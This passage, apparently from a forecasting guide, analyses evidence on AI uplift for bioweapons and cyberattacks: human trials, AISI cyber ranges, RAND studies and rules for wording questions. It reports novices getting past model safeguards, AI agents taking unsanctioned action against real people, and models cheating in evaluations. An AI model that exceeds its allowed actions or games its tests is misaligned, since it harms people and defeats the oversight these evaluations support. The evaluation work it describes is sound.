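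The older model did better than Opus 4.6 here, so the failure counts don't form a smooth trend either. The figure for Opus 4.5 also differs slightly from the 5.8 in that model's own system card, so a question that depended on the count would need to specify which document to use.

The figure of 4.3 critical failures may matter more than any of the ratios. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had set a second warning threshold of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. If the later trial used the same list of failures, Mythos Preview crossed that threshold. This does not mean that anyone produced a workable protocol. Anthropic expected even one critical failure to ruin a protocol, and the summary reports that nobody produced a complete one. In the catastrophic-scenario trial, graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

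It is less clear whether Anthropic was still running controlled trials late in the year. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examines the evidence for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, and mentions "several human-run and automated evaluations". According to MCNAIR, the company's conclusion about the most dangerous chemical and biological capabilities depended mostly on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts probe a model for dangerous abilities. Red-teaming can reveal that a model gives bad advice, but without a control group it does not measure uplift. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that every Anthropic system card will contain a new ratio.

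Other developers are a less promising source. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial the year before, and Epoch AI mentions one for Meta's Llama 3, so the list seems to cover only models that were current then. Epoch AI also points out that one company's tests are rarely run on another company's models, so nobody knows, for example, what ratio OpenAI's o4-mini would have had in Anthropic's planning trial.

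### An eight-day assessment of GPT-5.5

Outside testers can work quickly when they don't need a control group. SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran biology benchmarks, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in total questioning the models.

The later checkpoint scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than any human expert who had taken it. SecureBio also found that the models could plan experiments at the level of an ambitious postdoctoral project. However, no group of people attempted the same work without AI, so these results do not measure uplift.

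For the assessment, the checkpoints ran without the biological content filter that normally screens requests and answers, but they still had the refusals OpenAI had trained into them. The later checkpoint refused nothing on the virology test, but it fully or partly refused 23% of attempts at one DNA-design task and had high refusal rates on most of a protein-design test. SecureBio said this made it hard to judge how well the model could design proteins.

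The tested version therefore had fewer safeguards than the public product but more than a model prepared for a test of maximum capability. The Active Site trial also ran without safety classifiers and had a similarly intermediate level of safeguards. SecureBio found that the new checkpoint refused harmful requests less often than the older GPT-5.4, which made it look less safe. But GPT-5.4's refusals included those from its safety classifiers, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave once released.

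Refusals can reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher on the questions they answered, but Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%.

| Model | Rank on answered questions | Highest possible score if refusals count as zero |
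|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Above the GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | Above the GPT-5.5 checkpoint | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Below the other two | 99.9% |

Leaving out refused questions measures capability better, though the questions a model answers may be the easier ones. Counting refusals as zero is closer to what a user gets. Neither method is exact, because the GPT-5.5 checkpoint sometimes gave a partly correct answer after a stated refusal.

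### Novices using models that could refuse

The Scale AI and SecureBio study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a large trial of public access. Its participants could use several commercial models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The researchers don't describe removing any safeguards. Ten people without a science background spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, mostly did one longer computer-based task each.

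Besides the overall 4.16-fold gain, the study found that AI raised novices' average score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test from 10% to 41%. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the multiple-choice tests.

Zhang and colleagues also reported in their abstract that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information, meaning information with both harmless and harmful applications, despite the safeguards. In the fuller account, they make the weaker claim that 89.6% gave "no indication of difficulty" in overcoming safeguards. They used language models and text searches to analyse what participants had written, so a person who met a refusal and didn't mention it could have counted towards the 89.6%.

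The choice of questions matters even more. SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the eight tests in the study, to exclude openly hazardous material. A model can answer every question on it and still refuse to help with a weapon. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint similarly answered every virology question but refused to help with protein design. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which most of the public lacks.

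Zhang and colleagues concluded that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that safeguards in mid-2025 rarely stopped novices from getting useful answers to difficult biology questions with possible dangerous applications. That is still worrying, and more relevant to public access than any of Anthropic's ratios.

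The study also shows why public access is hard to assess by testing one product at a time. In SecureBio's tests, Opus 4 refused nearly all of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, yet novices in this study improved greatly on it. Only 11% of them used Opus 4, and other models were available. A trial in which everyone had only Opus 4 might have found much less uplift on that test, even though the model can answer the questions.

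### From capability to public access

Suppose the control group has an average score of *c*, people with an unrestricted model have an average of *m*, and safeguards remove all the benefit for a share *b* of users. If those users do as well as the controls, the average gain for the public is

(1 − b)(m − c)

In the Opus 4 planning trial, *m* − *c* was 38 points. If safeguards stopped half of all users from benefiting, the public gain would be 19 points. If they stopped 90%, it would be just under four. A question that required a gain of ten points would resolve "no" instead of "yes" if safeguards stopped more than about 74% of users.

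None of these trials measured *b*. Measuring it would require three groups working on the same task: one with the internet alone, one with the public product and one with the same model unrestricted. The formula also assumes that refusals don't slow users down. RAND's teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower than teams with the internet alone. That difference could be due to chance, but time lost to guardrails could make the public gain negative.

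Because safeguards usually reduce help, evidence about the public product sometimes bears on the unrestricted version, and vice versa. If people gain a lot from the public product, the underlying model can clearly provide that help. If people gain little from a well-prepared unrestricted version, the public product probably won't help them much either. The reverse inferences don't hold, because safeguards may remove a large uplift found without them, and refusals may explain a lack of uplift from the public product.

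Even the safer inferences have exceptions, because removing safeguards can change how well a model works. Anthropic found that the final, safety-trained versions of its models scored higher on one automated virology task than versions trained not to refuse, so the "unrestricted" versions' scores were not an upper limit on that task.

By 2026 Anthropic was selling its models in versions with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly, given the risk that people would misuse them for cyber attacks or weapons. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In Fable 5, the public version, a very broad range of biology questions causes the system to switch to the weaker Opus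 4.8, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A trial of unrestricted Mythos 5 could therefore correctly find large uplift from that model, while someone using Fable 5 for the same task might get most of their answers from Opus 4.8.

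## Automated cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute

Tests without human participants can produce results much faster than a trial. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts an AI model into a simulated company network, called a cyber range, and records how far the model gets in attacking the network on its own. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. AISI published the result on 1 December, 18 days after testing ended. The Active Site trial's publication lag was ten times as long.

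### The 2026 results

AISI's best-known range at the start of the year was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimated that it would take people 20 hours to complete. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. The report's place in AISI's dated list of posts shows that it came out by 20 April, at most 13 days after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. According to Digital Today, AISI reported on GPT-5.5, the second model to finish, on 30 April.

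In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, in three of ten (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three successes in ten to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time (P = 0.37). The Cooling Tower result matters more for forecasters. A question asking whether "Claude Mythos Preview" could complete that range would have looked like a "no" in April and a "yes" in May, because Anthropic had changed the model and kept the name.

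AISI then moved to harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest range so far, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

| Model | Announced or released | AISI's report | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
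| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | By 20 April | At most 13 days | The Last Ones, 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 1 December | Four to five months | Zero Energy, none |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 1 December | 89 days | Zero Energy, 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 1 December | 14 days | Zero Energy, 12 of 12 |

The September date comes from Mathrubhumi (2026), which also reports that OpenAI delayed public access to GPT-6 Astra because of its cyber abilities, so the gap from public release may be shorter. The longer gaps are probably weak evidence of how long AISI takes to test a model, because AISI may have been waiting for Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure.

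GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs rule out a low success rate, but they don't prove that it always succeeds. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs.

### Resolving a question about Zero Energy

Suppose someone had asked in September, "Will a model complete this test unaided by 31 December 2026?", with Zero Energy as the test. The natural answer is yes, with 30 days to spare. A forecaster who had bet on "no" would still have several objections to try:

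| Wording | What happened | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| "A model" | AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | The public could not use the versions tested |
| "Complete" | A fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs | A rule requiring success in every run might count it as a failure |
| "This test" | A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | AISI had designed a harder test |
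| "Unaided" | No person helped, and no security team fought back | The extra access was a form of help |
| "By 31 December" | AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and published before the deadline | None |

The setup error is the most serious of these. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models had no login credentials but could reach more internal systems than AISI intended. AISI said the models had effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. Two models have completed the test as AISI ran it, but none has been shown to complete the network as AISI designed it, so the answer depends on which of these "this test" means.

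"Yes" is the better answer to the question as worded. "Unaided" most naturally means without human help during the attack, and AISI described the range as solved. But these runs would not have met criteria that required the model to start outside the network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. That should show how much the error mattered, although forecasters could dispute whether the new version is still "this test".

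The lack of active defenders is a weaker objection. Zero Energy has automated security controls, and AISI never intended to have a security team respond during these runs. The lack of a team would matter a great deal to a question about whether AI can break into a real company, where staff might notice and stop the attack. The range is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no real users or cloud systems, so a model has less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

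Safeguards matter if the question concerns a publicly available model. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These rates can't be converted into a probability of completing Zero Energy, because the model would have to keep answering requests for hours during a long attack, while a persistent attacker could rephrase a refused request many times.

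Attackers may also get unrestricted models by downloading open-weight models and removing their safeguards. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. But AISI cautioned that its comparison did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

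The number of attempts can decide the answer too. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a 30% success rate, a single run would probably fail, but ten runs would include a success about 97% of the time. The resolution of a question about whether a model "can" complete a range therefore depends on the number of runs. It also depends on the compute budget. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. AISI also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

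People could also dispute what counts as a legitimate solution. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On a range with a planted route, testers can compare the route a model took with the one they intended. Zero Energy has no intended route, so judges would need a written rule to distinguish an original attack on the network from one that exploits a flaw in the testing equipment.

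### Why AISI can repeat the tests quickly

An automated test needs no recruitment, training or attendance, and testers can run many copies of a range at once. AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, whose *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises simultaneous ranges. The reported times show that AISI overlapped its runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its fastest was 5.3, so the 12 runs took at least 124 hours in total, more than the four-day (96-hour) test window.

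The runs are also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run, so all 12 runs would have cost around $2,000 if the mean was similar. GPT-6 Astra was slower and more expensive, at 42.6 hours and $429. These figures exclude staff costs and the five months spent building the range, but those costs don't rise much when AISI tests another model.

A range that has become too easy is hard to replace quickly. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. A question series based on the range could still detect a model that did worse or finished faster, but a higher success rate is no longer possible.

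Safety problems can also cause delays. During a routine cyber test this year, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 1 October it described security changes to its evaluations and said that work remained. The models had no internet access in the Zero Energy tests. A forecaster who assumes that AISI will always publish within three weeks of testing ignores the chance of another such interruption.

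Even quick results soon become outdated. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

### A trial with 157 people

AISI's cyber ranges do not compare groups of people, so they cannot measure uplift. To measure it, AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial.

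Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three sets of security challenges, each representing a complete attack. Half of the participants had access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND published the results on 28 May 2026, about four months after testing ended and more than nine months after GPT-5's release.

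The estimated uplift in completing a whole attack was generally not statistically significant. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for more technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder challenges, with or without AI.

The 18-point estimate is less certain than it looks, because RAND had to divide its participants by skill, which left fewer people in each comparison. Even if all 157 had been novices, the 95% margin of error on the gap between two equal groups could have been as much as 16 points. With half as many novices, it could have been as much as 22. A question that required a ten-point gain among novices would resolve "yes" on RAND's estimate, but would probably resolve "no" if it also required statistical significance.

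Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These figures are weaker evidence than the completion rates because they cover only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. For example, if AI helped some slower novices finish, the comparison would understate the time it saved.

Safeguards were active in this trial, unlike in AISI's tests. Half of the participants with AI met a refusal, and 40% of those (about a fifth of the AI group) needed at least three follow-up requests to get help. The result is therefore better evidence of the help the public can get from AI than of AI's capability.

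AISI's trend estimates give a rough idea of how much the four-month lag mattered. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November estimate. At the February rate, that length grows by about 80% in four months, but only about 9% in the 18 days it took to publish the GPT-6.2 Astra result. AISI later found that newer models had exceeded the trend, so the true difference is probably larger.

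Other evidence about people comes mostly from capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors solve security puzzles to find hidden pieces of text. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) notes that such contests offer controlled conditions and objective success criteria. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a contest with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less skilled teams did worse with it. RAND tentatively found the opposite pattern. But the contest doesn't overturn RAND's trial, because the teams weren't randomly assigned and directing the agents may have taken more skill than using RAND's chatbots.

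### The same challenges without the people

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), that made the trial look badly out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a programming agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used plain prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only to deal with stalled processes. People in the original trial had eight hours and nearly always failed the harder challenges.

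Sperisen and colleagues concluded that these attacks were now available to anyone who could install Claude Code. That is plausible, but they did not test it on novices. The earlier formula for safeguards also applies here, with *u*, the share of novices who can install the agent, get it to cooperate and leave it to work, in place of the share of users whom safeguards don't stop. On the harder challenges, people without AI almost always failed and the agent apparently almost always succeeded, so the uplift is roughly *u*. The gain would be about 50 percentage points if half of novices could get the agent working, and about 20 if a fifth could. The automated test narrows the uncertainty to *u*, which is much more than such a test can do for laboratory work that people must carry out by hand.

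The rerun was flawed because one model used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. Anyone judging whether a model succeeded "unaided" would need to know that testers had restored the system to its original state between runs. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that attack-only tests leave out the help AI gives to defenders, and recommend adding people who can detect and counter an attack. This would make the tests more realistic but slower, more expensive and dependent on the defenders' skill.

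A new human trial could measure *u* directly and might not need many participants. If 5% of controls and 50% of people with an agent completed one of RAND's harder challenges, the sample-size formula used earlier for laboratory trials gives about 13 people per group. The approximation is rough for groups that small. RAND needed far more people to look for a modest effect from chatbots. Where agents have a large effect, researchers could get human evidence in weeks if they can find control participants willing to work without AI.

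## Checking 2025 laboratory advice against 2026 models

RAND could rerun its cyber challenges without people because the agent carried out the attacks itself. Nobody can repeat the Active Site trial that way because laboratory work still needs people to do it. But researchers have a record of what the trial's novices asked the AI models and what advice they got, and can compare that advice with a newer model's. SecureBio and RAND published such a comparison on 6 November 2026, more than 14 months after the last laboratory session.

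Some people thought the trial's lack of a clear gain confirmed that biology depends on skills learned only by practice, while others thought the mid-2025 models weren't good enough. Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the transcripts to find out how much of the failure was due to bad advice.

### Finding the mistakes

The trial's organiser, writing for METR in February, asked how anyone could search hundreds of pages of conversation for places where the models gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues first used the study's metadata to reconstruct each participant's timeline. They then looked at steps that participants could complete entirely on a computer, starting with planning the DNA assembly task. Participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a library of 17 and choose a suitable method for joining them.

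The researchers gave three reasons for starting there: nobody who got this step wrong could succeed at the later laboratory work, a model with enough context should have been able to answer correctly, and the participants' notebooks made the outcome fairly easy to check. Those reasons are sensible, but choosing this step also makes it easier to blame bad advice, because the step has a definite right answer and requires no manual skill.

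In the original count, almost nobody failed at this step. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to assemble the DNA, so the hands-on work seemed to be the difficult part. However, many of the 56 had requested extra pieces along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted again, based on the pieces and method that each person's notebook recorded for their last attempt.

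| Stage | People who reached it | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 27 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 4 |
| Assembled the DNA | 12 | 17 |

Thirty-one people therefore made their last attempt with a plan that could not work. Among the 29 whose plan could work, 41% succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56. The researchers say only that the success rate for the hands-on step "could be as high as 41%", because the people with bad plans might have failed that step anyway. The sample is also small, and 12 successes among 29 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 59%.

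Counting only the last attempt could misclassify failures in either direction. Someone who spent weeks on a wrong plan and found the right one in the final days would count as a hands-on failure, even if lost time was the cause. Someone who started with the right pieces, made a mistake at the bench and then tried different pieces would count as a planning failure.

The recount came nearly nine months after the trial's publication and reduced the number of participants who had chosen correctly from 56 to 33. A forecasting question about that step could have had one answer in February and another in November. The recount did not change the number who assembled the DNA or the trial's main result.

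Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models avoid several of the old mistakes. In their example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces and the wrong method, while a 2026 model gets both right. A chart below the example shows advice becoming more accurate between the two dates. They conclude that the 2025 models "did not provide the same level of help" that a text-based source could in 2026 (quoted in Turner, 2026, *November 2026 links*).

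They also found that the 2025 models were much worse at handling low-quality prompts. This may matter more to novices than average accuracy does, because beginners often don't know which details a model needs. Experts write most biology benchmarks and tend to ask clear questions, so the transcripts, which contain beginners' actual questions, are a better test of advice for beginners.

### How much the bad advice could explain

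A notebook records which pieces a participant used, but it may not record why. The participant may have followed wrong advice, misunderstood correct advice or never asked. Some people in the AI group hardly used the models. The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice, but that doesn't mean AI misled all 27 people who used the wrong pieces.

If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA. That is 32% of the AI group, twice the actual 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If the 31 people with bad plans had been given workable ones but succeeded half as often as the others, the total would have been about 18 people, or 24%. The control group's rate was 18%, so fixing the plans might have given the AI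 group a lead of roughly 6 to 14 percentage points.

Members of the control group had to make the same choice without AI, and presumably some of them also chose badly. Counting the people in the AI group who used the wrong pieces helps explain why few of them succeeded, but explaining why they did no better than the controls requires counting the controls who made the same mistake. The AI models merely failed to help if the controls used the wrong pieces equally often, but they may have done harm if the controls did so less often.

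DNA assembly was also only one of the three core tasks. In the AI group, 18% produced the harmless virus, so even if everyone had assembled the DNA, at most 18% could have completed all three tasks, compared with the 5.2% who did. To exceed 18%, novices would also have needed better help with producing the virus.

### The case for hands-on skill

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors and can't get them by reading. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as the muscle memory and sense memory used in a delicate procedure. If the lack of it is the main barrier, most novices will be unable to do the work even with perfect written advice from a model.

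SecureBio's scientists disagree. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, say that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn:

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
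| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. As evidence that ordinary people can learn those skills, they cite the 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a biological engineering competition each year. These numbers are weak evidence against Olvera, because degree students have teachers to correct their mistakes. Mak also worked on the transcript analysis, so the two SecureBio articles are not independent.

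The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had very little instruction. About four in five people in each group passed the liquid-measuring warm-up, which fits the claim that novices can pick up manual techniques in weeks. The recount is also evidence against the strongest form of Olvera's view, that novices with a correct plan would still nearly always fail, because 12 of the 29 people who planned correctly succeeded. The other 17 failed, so hands-on work remained a serious obstacle even with a correct plan. In this task, bad plans account for more failures (31) than bench work does (17), subject to the earlier reservations about last attempts.

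Some of what looks like a lack of manual skill may be a lack of judgement about what to do next, and models are still weak at making such judgements. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that a real laboratory had at 20 decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them to commit to the next step. It graded each answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria.

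The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert might give such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice usually couldn't. The benchmark may be somewhat harsh, since a decision that differed from the laboratory's could have been just as good. Still, a 2026 model that always picks the right pieces of DNA may be much less useful to a novice whose experiment has failed for no obvious reason.

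The dispute affects which forecasting questions are worth asking. According to the passage Turner quotes, Rodriguez and colleagues think that if tacit knowledge is an insurmountable barrier, biosecurity work should focus more on trained insiders and on AI agents that misuse contract laboratories. A question about novices' completion rates would then not cover the people who matter most.

### Putting old questions to new models

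*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. By that standard, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger. In one 2023 study, for example, 55% of the citations ChatGPT produced were fake, but the recent models rarely invented any when given the same prompts.

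The expired findings were mostly failures of capability, as is recommending the wrong DNA pieces, so it is more plausible that 2026 models have improved on the advice in the transcripts. But Queen and Zou studied models alone, and could give the same prompt to any number of them. A conversation with a person is harder to reuse because each message depends on the previous answer. A participant who had received better advice in the first reply would have asked something different next.

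Researchers can check 2025 laboratory advice against a 2026 model in at least three ways. They can send the new model only the participant's opening message, which leaves out everything the participant explained later. They can give it the old conversation up to some point and ask for the next reply, but it then has to work from the older model's mistakes. Or they can have another AI system play the participant, but the result then depends on how well that system imitates a confused beginner. A model could do well by one method and badly by another, so a forecasting question should specify which method counts.

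If researchers pick passages from the conversations because the old model went wrong there, almost any new model will look better, even one that makes just as many mistakes elsewhere. Researchers can avoid this by drawing passages at random before grading either model's advice. Graders should also not know which model wrote which answer.

This check also needs a rule for scoring refusals, as SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 did, because a 2026 model with its normal safeguards might refuse some of the participants' questions. Even for a single model, the result can depend on the date of the test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses to a fixed set of 542 biology prompts. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%.

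Finally, the November article gives the correct choice of DNA pieces, so later models may have been trained on the answer. Anyone repeating the comparison in 2027 would do better to use unpublished parts of the transcripts.

### Two questions for the same evidence

Suppose a forecasting platform had asked these questions in September 2026:

1. By 31 December 2026, will a published analysis find that 2026 models give more accurate advice than mid-2025 models on problems from the Active Site trial?
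2. By 31 December 2026, will a published study find that novices with 2026 models complete the trial's core tasks more often than novices with the internet alone?

The first question should resolve "yes". Rodriguez and colleagues compared advice from the two periods, found that the newer advice was better, and published almost eight weeks before the deadline. The question doesn't set a minimum improvement or specify a product, so any improvement is enough. A stricter version, such as one requiring a 20-point gain from a named model with its public safeguards on, would need a figure for that exact model and setting.

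Their analysis can't resolve the second question, because no novice in it used a 2026 model. Better advice removes one obstacle, but novices would still have to ask for it, recognise that it was right, follow it and do the laboratory work. An accurate model doesn't guarantee that users will recognise or follow correct advice. Business of Tech (2025) reported on an Oxford study in which language models alone identified the relevant medical condition in 94.9% of test cases. People using the models identified it less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than a control group without the models' help.

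Without a new human trial by the deadline, the second question resolves "no", or N/A if its rules provide for missing evidence. A forecaster could still reasonably raise the probability that 2026 models help novices in the laboratory, but the effect might be hard to detect. If better planning raised success at DNA assembly from the controls' 18% to the optimistic 32%, a trial would need about 160 people per group by the sample-size formula used earlier, roughly twice as many as Active Site had.

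## Wording a question with one deadline and a defined model

Besides setting a rule for missing evidence, a question's writer has to decide which dates matter, which model counts and which safeguards it must have. All of this belongs in the resolution criteria. Metaculus rarely uses the background section to resolve a question, so a definition that appears only there may not count.

### Dates and the wait between them

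An uplift question needs a last test date and a later publication date:

> The last participant finishes by 30 June 2027, and the researchers publish the results by 31 March 2028.

Nine months is a cautious time to wait for a trial with people to be published. AISI published its automated test of GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after finishing it, RAND took about four months to publish its cyber trial, and Active Site took 180 days. A three-month wait would have been long enough only for AISI's test, and a six-month wait would barely have covered Active Site's trial. Nine months may still be too short for some trials, because these figures leave out any that researchers never published.

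Someone who made a forecast on 1 January 2027 might wait 15 months to learn how good it was, even though testing would end within six months. On Manifold, the wait also ties up traders' play money. Manifold lets users borrow against their bets, but only in markets with more than ten traders. The pandemic-agents and developer markets narrowly qualified, with 13 each.

The answer may also arrive too late to guide a decision. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow more than fivefold in nine months. An official choosing safeguards in July 2027 could still use the forecast, which is available as soon as people make it, but the delay is a bigger problem if the official needs the measured result.

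While a study awaits publication, its researchers know the result and could forecast with that knowledge. For events whose timing is unknown, Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend closing the question retroactively, to a point before the event began. Metaculus allows this only if the outcome doesn't depend on the timing. A question about one fixed version of a model should qualify if it resolves N/A when publication is late. A question that resolves "no" when the study is late does not qualify, and neither does one about frontier models, because a later trial would test better models.

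### Defining the model

| Sample wording | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Model A, in the version released on 1 February 2027" | Everyone knows what counts | Few studies will qualify, and users may have moved on |
| "Any AI model released to the public by 30 June 2027" | Many studies qualify | A study that finds no uplift from one model says little about the others |
| "A frontier model at the time of testing" | The question stays current | Someone has to define "frontier" |

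The legal definition of "frontier" in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law on AI developers, doesn't fit this purpose. It covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a model above that threshold remains a "frontier model" however far newer ones surpass it.

Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* instead counts a model as frontier if it set a new time-horizon record at release. That definition depends on which models METR measures. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in August the list still had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A simpler rule is "the most capable model that its developer offered to the public on the first day of testing". Checking this usually requires only the developer's announcements, but the rule would also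 admit a weak developer's best model unless the question lists the developers that count.

"Released" needs a definition too. California's law provides a useful one, under which a model is not deployed if outsiders have access mainly to develop or evaluate it. SecureBio's eight days of access to GPT-5.5 before launch would therefore not count as a release.

Many trials don't test one finished model throughout, so the criteria should cover the common exceptions:

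| What the trial did | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Offered several models | "The trial can settle a question about a named model only if participants had no other AI model." |
| Added a model midway | "The result describes the models available at the first session, if later additions were available in at most a third of sessions." |
| Did not name its models | "The trial cannot settle a question about a named model. It can settle a broader one if the researchers confirm that every model qualifies." |
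| Used an unreleased checkpoint | "The trial counts if the developer reports that the released version performs about as well." |

The Active Site trial as a whole would qualify under the rule on additions, because GPT-5 was available in 12 of 39 sessions, or 31%. The trial's RNA exercise would not qualify, because participants had GPT-5 in 12 of its 17 sessions. Under the checkpoint rule, Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4.5 would qualify, but its trial of Claude Sonnet 4 would not, because it used an early snapshot that Anthropic thought was probably weaker than the final model.

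If a trial of a weaker checkpoint could settle the question as "yes" but never as "no", a forecaster who understood the rule would raise the probability for reasons unrelated to the model. This problem remains even though the released model should help at least as much as the checkpoint.

### Safeguards on, off or both

A question about what members of the public can do should require the public configuration:

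> Participants use the model through ordinary accounts, with the filters, refusals and account rules that apply to the public.

The word "ordinary" matters because some customers have fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, provides for trusted users who are exempt from its filters. A trial with these users' accounts would test a product that Anthropic offers, but not the one most customers get.

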